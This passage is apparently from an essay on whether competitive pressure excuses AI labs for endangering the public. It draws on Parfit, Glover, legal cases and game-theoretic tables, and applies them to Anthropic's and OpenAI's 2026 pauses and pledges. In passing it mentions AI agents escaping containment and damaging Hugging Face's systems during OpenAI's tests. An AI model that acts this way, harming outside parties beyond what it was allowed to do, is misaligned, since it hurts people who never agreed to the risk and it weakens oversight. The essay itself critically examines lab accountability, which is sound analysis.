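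Applbaum also imagines how Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, might have defended his career. Sanson served Louis XVI, executed him after the Revolution, and then executed the leaders of successive defeated factions. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, Sanson tells the writer Mercier that any number of vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, but only Sanson could execute him, and that without an executioner there would be vigilante justice. Mercier answers that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to become an executioner.

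Sanson claims that his replacements would do something worse, so he is closer to a lab that promises to be more careful than to one that says its conduct makes no difference. But he also executed innocent people when a court had condemned them. Even if Paris was better off with an executioner, each killing may still have been wrong, and he may still have deserved blame for it. A lab's version of his defence is weaker, because no court or legislature has ordered it to risk anybody's life.

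### Two bullets

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so philosophers call his death overdetermined. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, neither gunman harmed him, because he would have died from the other bullet. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

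Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group such that the victim would have been unharmed if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but no bystanders. So neither gunman may fire, and neither can escape blame by citing what the other did.

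In the public goods game, the bystander loses everything once the players keep too many tokens. A player who keeps his tokens after that takes nothing more from her. But if all the players choose at the same time, he and the others who keep their tokens ruin her together. The catastrophe that the labs fear hasn't happened yet, so no lab can say that it is acting after the damage is done.

Racing labs differ from the gunmen because one lab's model would probably cause the disaster before the others could. They are more like the assassin Sassan, who shoots Victor while Baxter waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. If two labs would each cause a catastrophe unless the other did so first, people would be safe only if both acted differently, so neither lab can excuse itself by saying the other would have caused the catastrophe anyway. But Parfit's principle gives less guidance about a lab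 that would make the disaster less likely by joining the race.

Glover also considers harms that build up gradually. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where each of a hundred people has a plate of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no villager would notice what any one bandit took, but they all go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch.

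In Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics class, a student objects that dividing a harm among the people who cause it doesn't always show that anyone has acted wrongly. Each driver's share of the air pollution in Los Angeles, for example, is tiny. The objection is fair, but it helps the labs very little, because only a handful of companies lead the field and each one's share of the pressure on the others is therefore large.

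### Whether rivals are really committed to racing

The replaceability reply assumes that rivals will continue regardless of what the lab does, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that people race to AGI if they make their decisions about AI mainly to get there before everyone else. They write mostly about the self-interest of states but think their arguments also undermine the moral case for racing.

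They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise two of them. They lower the value of a race that both sides join from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and safety tests are of little use if nobody will risk stopping when a model fails them. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner will dominate the loser, who could steal the leading model or sabotage its development.

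| What happens | Value to me, according to supporters of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner will dominate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither of us races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only I race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only my rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| We both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better for me whatever my rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this is no longer true after their revisions, because if my rival holds back, I now get 3 whether or not I race. But racing is still better if he races, so it is the better choice under the revised payoffs whenever I have any doubt that he will hold back and can't influence his choice.

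Their argument therefore depends on how much my choice influences my rival's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he will hold back if I race. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to me. Holding back is worth 3*q*, where *q* is the chance that he will hold back if I do. This is more than 1.4 when *q* is above about 47%. So I should hold back if doing so would raise his chance of holding back from 20% to, say, 50%, but not if it would raise it only to 30%.

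Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe the influence is substantial, because racing persuades rivals that they need to race too. They take no position on what an actor should do if its opponent were certain to race regardless, since they think no opponent is. They also argue that cooperation would bring further benefits. If so, mutual restraint is worth more than 3, and the game becomes like that of director A, who holds back if she is confident enough that B will. Finally, they raise the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case holding back alone might be better than racing.

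They also argue that there was not yet a race to AGI when they wrote. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and developers released many frontier models openly. They cite a study that found little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. This evidence is more about countries than companies, so it does little to show whether OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did.

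Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that people are building AI as fast as they can but asks whether speed is in their interest. She argues that an event where every prize is for winning at checkers isn't really a chess tournament, even if champions are playing chess there. She also imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether a horse contains treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities pull them in is a poor reason to pull in a bigger one.

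Grace is right that this matters when someone endangers other people in order to win. But the replaceability reply is about what rivals will do, not what would be good for them. If a neighbouring city is determined to bring in a horse full of soldiers who will attack everyone, everyone is still in danger, even though the city is making a mistake. Her argument works better against the claim that rivals can't change course. If they are racing because they have misjudged their own interests, better evidence might persuade them to stop, whereas it wouldn't if racing really were in their interests.

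A true race also needs a finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI would have one only if some system improved itself so quickly that whoever built it first had everything and everyone else had nothing. But nobody would have time to correct such a system's faults as it became more powerful, so the winner would probably lose control of it. If progress is slower, being a few months behind is less disastrous. In both cases, a lab's claim that it must win is weaker. Commercial rivals might still carry on without a finish line, because a company can lose a great deal of money by coming second.

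Rivals might also replace a lab only after a delay. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Other researchers were already exploring similar methods, but companies invested far more in them after seeing them work. This suggests that a leading lab can get its competitors to do sooner what they would have done later. However, competitors released their own reasoning models within months, so withholding a known method may not delay the field for long. Even where the reply is partly true, then, stopping may still postpone the danger.

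### When every lab gives the same reply

Now suppose there are only two labs, A and B, whose directors care only about the total risk. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for each pair of choices.

| | B stays out | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays out | 1% | 10% |
| A races | 10% | 9% |

If director A is sure that B will race, she lowers the risk from 10% to 9% by racing too, perhaps because the labs share what they learn about safety. Director B can say the same about A. Both are right, but together they have raised the risk to 9% from the 1% it would have been if neither had raced. Like Parfit's gunmen, each can show that acting differently alone would not have helped.

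Each director has treated the other's decision as settled. Let *p* be the chance, in director A's view, that B will stay out. If A stays out, the risk is 10 − 9*p* per cent. If A races, it is 9 + *p* per cent. Staying out is safer whenever *p* is above 10%, so racing lowers the risk only if she is more than 90% confident that B will race. The threshold depends on the numbers, but whenever mutual restraint is much safer than a race, and adding a careful lab makes the race only slightly safer, even a small chance that the rival would stay out is a strong reason not to join.

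The prediction that rivals will race can also be self-fulfilling. If A races because it expects B to, B sees A racing and becomes more confident that restraint is hopeless. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment reacted to each other's unsafe choices in much this way, though only for small prizes. The prediction also lets A avoid answering for its part in starting the race, just as a general can avoid answering for starting a war by insisting that it was inevitable.

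A lab may reply that it can't change what the others believe. B has its own investors, fears competitors other than A, and might treat A's withdrawal as an opportunity. This reply would be strong if there were thousands of frontier labs. Glover remarks that no voter would be swayed by whether a party received 8,341,692 votes last time or 8,341,691. But he also describes spirals, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it, as when people abandon a currency because others are. The leading labs are few and watch each other closely, so a decision by one of them is much more noticeable than a single vote.

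The reply is still partly right. A lab that quietly stopped might have little effect on its rivals, and one that stopped because it was short of money would have even less. But a lab could instead publicly offer to delay a particular model for three months if its main rivals did the same, and let outsiders check that it complied. Antitrust law might limit what it could agree with them, but it could also put the proposal to the government. If the rivals refused, the lab would have much better evidence that they were committed to racing. A lab that has never made such an offer lacks good grounds for claiming to be more than 90% certain of this.

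### Doing harm with a smaller net effect

Doing harm doesn't become allowing it just because someone else would have done the same harm. Sassan did harm to Victor even though Baxter was ready to shoot. Likewise, if a lab's model kills people, the lab has done that harm, even if a rival's model would have killed them a month later.

But Baxter's presence does reduce the harm Sassan does, since Victor loses only the few seconds he would have lived before Baxter fired. Victor can still complain that Sassan had no right to kill him, and the presence of a second murderer doesn't make Sassan any less blameworthy. The smaller loss matters only if Sassan has a good reason to shoot. If killing Victor were the only way to stop Baxter from killing five others as well, the killing would be easier to justify than if Victor would otherwise have lived for decades.

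So a lab that shows only that its rivals would create the same danger has shown that staying out would achieve little, but it hasn't given the people it endangers a reason to accept the danger from the lab. The critic's claim stands: the lab still has a duty not to endanger others even when its rivals breach that duty. The lab might still be able to justify its conduct by showing that it makes people safer.

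The critic's claim that a racing lab creates a risk is true of all the risk from the lab's own models, whatever its rivals do. But if she means that the lab makes a catastrophe more likely overall, she needs evidence that it adds more risk by speeding up the field than it removes by making the field safer. A lab that claims the opposite needs evidence too, and the fact that its rivals are racing doesn't provide it.

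## How much competition can excuse

A lab can't justify endangering outsiders just by comparing itself with a taxpayer or by pointing out that its rivals would create the same danger. Competition might still help its case in other ways. A lab director who appeals to competition could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | How she might put it | What it would show if it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
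| Unfairness | Restraint would cost us and reward our rivals | A justification: the lab had no duty to hold back alone |
| Duress | We would not survive | An excuse: racing was wrong, but few people could have resisted the pressure |
| Futility | Nothing would change if we stopped | A partial justification: racing does less harm than it seems to |
| Lesser evil | Our presence lowers the danger | A full justification: the lab was right to race |

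The kind of defence a lab has matters in practice. If racing is right, other people have a reason to let the lab carry on, but if the lab only has an excuse, they may still try to stop it. An excuse also can't help a director decide whether to start a training run, because she can't settle that question by noting that people would forgive her afterwards.

### Unfairness, futility and the habits of an industry

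A lab that holds back alone may have a fair complaint against rivals who exploit its restraint, but it has no such complaint against the people it would otherwise endanger. Negligence law works similarly. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter in harbour. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug companies supplied radios. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device, and that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

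But delaying a model costs much more than a radio did. Hand later suggested a test for costlier precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a lab $2 billion and cut the chance of its agents doing $300 billion of damage by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $3 billion of expected damage, so the lab should wait.

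These figures are invented, but the test also complicates the unfairness claim. Much of the $2 billion the lab would lose would go to its rivals, as customers switched to their models. That hurts the lab, but for society it is mostly a transfer rather than a loss, so the delay may cost society much less than the lab's accounts suggest.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that a company may cut its prices even if this ruins a rival, because price competition generally gives people better goods for less money. The permission depends on that result, so it doesn't cover profits that come from pushing costs onto outsiders or exploiting customers' ignorance. On Heath's view, a lab may take a rival's customers by building a better model, but not by saving money on containment.

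A working radio would have helped the T.J. Hooper even if no other tug had carried one. Similarly, containing a lab's own agents helps even if rivals don't contain theirs, so the claim that acting alone is futile doesn't apply. That claim has more force when a lab is deciding whether to train a model that several rivals are about to match. But a lab that says its choices change nothing can't also justify racing by saying that its presence lowers the danger.

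### Duress and necessity

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, excuses some people who commit crimes under duress. Someone must have used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist. A person who recklessly put herself in a situation where such pressure was likely cannot use the defence. English law does not allow the defence for murder, however serious the threat.

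A racing lab falls well short of this standard, because it chose to enter the race and its competitors threaten to take its customers, which is lawful. Morality may be more forgiving than the law, since most of us would feel some sympathy for a shopkeeper who cut corners because he was about to lose his home. But the end of a company is less serious than the death of a person. A frontier lab's engineers could find other jobs, and its investors chose to risk their money. The people its models endanger could lose far more without having chosen the risk.

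Even the fear of death doesn't always justify harming someone else. In July 1884 the yacht Mignonette sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks Tom Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed the seventeen-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already very ill. The survivors ate him, and a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. Dudley and Stephens could therefore argue that they had to kill him to survive and that sparing him would not have saved him. The court still convicted them of murder and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

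Their desperation was treated as a reason for mercy, but not as a justification for the killing. Lord Coleridge, the chief justice, admitted that judges must often "set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". He also objected that a defence of necessity would let the person who profits from it decide when it applies. Labs raise the same problem, because a lab that says it has to race is judging a question in which it has an enormous financial interest. The comparison is imperfect, though, since Dudley chose a victim and killed him on purpose, while a lab puts everyone at risk.

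### What restraint has cost the labs

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested one AI company could not slow down without help from regulators. We can test this claim against the labs' conduct during the rest of the year.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.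 In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company no longer promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The change went further than the reason for it required. Anthropic could have kept its promise and added an exception for the situation it feared, but it gave up the promise before that situation had arisen. The company is still free to pause, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it says that it "would strongly consider" doing so even where no commitment requires it. But outsiders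 can't rely on that statement as much as they could on a promise to pause.

Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei estimates, in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the wait "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The US government also imposed delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic was still able to sell shares to the public in November, in what Tech Trenches describes as an $81 billion offering.

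OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for models the company was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Brockman said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". That month the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November.

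Anthropic announced a further delay in November, moving the start of pretraining for its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller research projects in the meantime. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began testing a rule under which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

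Amodei wants a law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which is 46 to 76 days longer than the wait Anthropic imposes on itself. That difference is an unusually clear measure of the restraint a lab is postponing until its rivals have to match it. Anthropic has a reason for the difference, because the leading American labs are only a few months apart and a 90-day wait might erase the leader's whole advantage, but losing the lead is much less serious than going out of business.

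Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic decides which research the 14-day rule covers. The blog also found the delay mentioned in Anthropic's October prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Its author concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the delay if it were a cover for racing.

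An unverified delay may still make people safer, but it gives rivals little assurance and so does little to bring about mutual restraint. It is also weak evidence of how much ground a lab loses by slowing down. OpenAI slowed down in the same autumn, so Anthropic may have lost less than it would have by slowing down alone.

Even with these doubts, the labs' conduct shows that they can survive some restraint. It doesn't show that one of them could stop for a year while the others raced. Duress is therefore a very weak excuse for refusing a delay of a few weeks, but it gets stronger as the delay gets longer. A lab can't take credit for surviving a delay that set it back and then claim that another of the same length would destroy it.

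### Why a net benefit is not enough

The claim that a careful lab lowers the danger is the most serious of the four, because it rests on the interests of the people at risk rather than the lab's own. But a lesser-evil justification requires more than a small net benefit. Pushing the boulder towards Charlie would kill him and save two others, and it still seems wrong, though we might think differently if it would save a city.

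The distinction between doing and allowing harm makes this bar higher for labs than their public statements usually suggest. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would save a million people by speeding up medical research, but would also create a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model kills all 8 billion of us. The release would cause 800,000 expected deaths, so it is better on a simple count. But the lab would be killing anyone its model killed, whereas by waiting it would only allow people to die of diseases it didn't cause. If a death the lab causes counts one and a half times as much as a death it allows, the release is worse, because its expected deaths count as 1.2 million, against the 1 million allowed by waiting.

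A lab that says it is keeping a worse company from winning is claiming to prevent deaths it would otherwise allow. I think the bar for justifying harm on these grounds should be lower if the lab really does reduce everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe. Nobody could then complain of being sacrificed for somebody else, though people could still complain that they weren't asked. Smaller harms are different because they often fall on people who get no protection in return. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests that could make up for having to repair its systems.

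A lesser-evil justification also fails if the agent could have achieved the same good with less harm. The Model Penal Code denies this justification to a person accused of recklessness if she was reckless in bringing about the emergency. A lab that hurried its rivals can't fully rely on the danger they now pose as a justification.

### The race to the top

Amodei mainly argues that Anthropic makes the industry safer by setting an example, which he calls the "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may have to match its good practices to attract staff. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

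Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but some of Anthropic's defenders argue for that. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only about 60% if another company does. He concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

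This leaves out the possibility that Anthropic will race and lose. Let *w* be the chance that it wins, and suppose that its presence adds *a* percentage points to the total risk by making everyone hurry. The risk is 40% if Anthropic stays out. If it races, the risk in percentage points is

20*w* + 40(1 − *w*) + *a* = 40 − 20*w* + *a*.

Racing therefore lowers the risk only if *a* is less than 20*w*. If Anthropic has a one in four chance of winning, its presence must add less than five percentage points of risk. Nobody knows whether it does, and RogerDearnaley's percentages are guesses too. Even if Anthropic were sure to win, the public would still face a 20% chance of disaster, so the argument supports racing only while there is no realistic way for all the labs to slow down.

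A lab has to be fast to win, but it can set an example without being first. Amodei thinks a lab's example influences the others more when it leads, though he says in a footnote that the example still works to some extent from behind. So Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gains by leading is worth the extra speed it forces on everyone else.

There is some evidence that good examples spread. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators, though according to Zvi, the labs have not given the evaluators everything an employee could see. Bad examples can spread too. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, some people asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

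In December 2026 Zvi criticised the race to the top. He argued that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic draws its rivals into racing on capabilities as well as safety. He thinks its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and if so, the trade is bad for the public. He also complained that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would realise in time if it couldn't.

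It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a LessWrong post, calls Anthropic's plan a failure because it hasn't persuaded other companies to stop racing. But it also points out that Elon Musk's company xAI was founded before Anthropic released its first Claude model, so at least one competitor didn't need Claude's success to enter the race.

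The missing safety argument is a bigger problem for Amodei. Someone who endangers others in order to protect them should be able to show them why she expects it to work. Amodei instead defends Anthropic's record by listing choices that cost it money, including strict filters against biological weapons, which also frustrate legitimate biologists, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had listed conduct that counts against the company, including the withdrawn pledge, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

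Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that Anthropic's safety policy needed to be flexible, but he accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. His list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than profit, but it can't show that Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk.

### The fear that an authoritarian state will win

Amodei also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This could be a strong reason for democratic countries to stay ahead, since a dictatorship with far more capable AI might be able to dominate the rest of the world. It is a much weaker reason for one American lab to race another. If all the American labs slowed down together, none of them would fall behind the others, and their lead over China would shrink only by the length of the delay.

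According to Amodei, American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Zvi notes that Amodei also thinks the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, would protect the lead without exposing anyone to an uncontrolled model. If they work, they are a less harmful way to keep the lead than racing.

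Racing can also help the rival it is supposed to defeat. If a foreign government steals an American lab's model weights, it gets the benefit of the lab's work without doing it. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to guard against theft, so the delay may have served the goal of staying ahead.

The fear of authoritarian states is a stronger objection to a long halt than to a short one, because China might use a long halt to catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restraint is hardest to achieve internationally and that regulation within a country is more promising. The risk that China catches up is a reason to limit how long democratic countries slow down without an agreement with China, but it doesn't show that they should go as fast as they can.

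### An offer, a prediction or a threat

A lab's statement that it will stop if its rivals must stop too could be an offer, a prediction or a threat. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished offers, which would make you better off than you would be in the expected course of events, from threats, which would make you worse off. But it is sometimes unclear what we should expect. In Nozick's example, a master who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the master ought to behave.

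A taxpayer who says she will pay more if others do is making an offer on either comparison, because nobody has a right to her extra money. A lab is in the master's position if the public has a right not to face the danger it creates. In that case the lab is proposing to stop doing something it shouldn't be doing anyway, which makes Sacks's comparison with blackmail partly right. But someone making a threat normally uses the harm as leverage. The labs seem to race for commercial and strategic reasons, and there is no good evidence that they do it to frighten legislators into passing the laws they prefer.

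The statement may instead be a prediction that competition will keep everyone racing until there is a law. In his 1991 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen showed what can be wrong with such a prediction. A kidnapper might argue that children should be with their parents, that the parents won't get their child back unless they pay him, and so they should pay. A friend of the family could make the same argument without embarrassment, but it sounds appalling from the kidnapper because he is the one who makes the second premise true.

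A senator can reasonably argue that we need a law because the labs will race without one. A lab that makes the same argument is partly predicting its own choices. It can treat its rivals' racing as a fact it has to deal with, but it owes the public a reason for its own decision to race.

The statement is best read as an offer, but then the lab has to say what it is offering. Anthropic's policy comes close to doing so. The company promises that once it has a model that could replace its whole research staff or would dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety standards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show it has contained catastrophic risk.

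These promises leave a large gap, because neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the labs say they are in. The second promise is also easy to escape, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Tech Trenches described an earlier pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". If there were four relevant competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

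Others have suggested a more active approach. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all frontier labs to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. At a staff meeting later that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rivals would join, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An agreement among a few rich companies could also protect them from newcomers, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has called the labs' proposals a cartel, according to Huang and Isaac. That risk is a good reason to involve governments and outside experts in setting the terms, but it doesn't excuse a lab for failing to propose any.

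### The duties that remain

Someone who is fully justified in causing harm can still owe duties to the people harmed. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock in Duluth during a storm, and the waves drove it repeatedly against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the captain had acted prudently but made the ship's owners pay for the damage, because they had saved their ship at the dock owner's expense. If a lab endangers outsiders for a good reason, it should likewise pay for the harm it does to them. It can't compensate anyone after an extinction, so the greater the possible harm, the more its duty to outsiders has to consist of taking precautions.

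A lab that defends its work as the lesser evil also has a duty to disclose its evidence, because otherwise nobody else can check whether it is right. According to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, Altman says OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that a system is safe enough, before some of its frontier training runs. Outsiders would need to see these safety cases to judge whether they justify the risk. Evaluators embedded in a lab can help, but they can't tell the public everything. When the testing organisation METR reported on its work inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

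A lab that says only a joint slowdown would work has a duty to help bring one about. This includes offering rivals specific terms and supporting laws that would restrict the lab itself. If it lobbied against such laws while using their absence as an excuse, it would be responsible for part of the pressure it complains about.

The table grades types of conduct, starting with the hardest to excuse. A single company may do several of these things at once.

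| What the lab does | Strongest defence | How much it excuses | Duties that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs agents without properly checking their containment | Duress | Almost nothing, because the checks cost little | Stop and fix the containment, warn everyone affected, pay for the damage |
| Builds and runs a model it can't reliably control to gain or keep the lead | Lesser evil | Little, unless it can show that leading makes people much safer | Delay, let outsiders examine its safety case, offer rivals a joint delay |
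| Withdraws a safety pledge because rivals may not match it | Lesser evil | Some, if it withdraws only what the feared situation requires | Keep the rest of the pledge, disclose what would trigger the exception |
| Stays near the frontier with strong precautions but doesn't push it forward | Lesser evil | Possibly everything, if the evidence shows that its presence lowers the total risk | Publish that evidence, compensate those it harms, work for common limits |
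| Sells a model that offers users no more dangerous help than rivals' models do | Futility | Much of the blame for misuse that would happen anyway, but none for weak safeguards | Maintain safeguards, report misuse, pay for harm caused by its own carelessness |
| Waits for others before spending more on shared safety research | Unfairness | Most or all of it, once the lab has paid its fair share | Support a rule that makes every lab pay |
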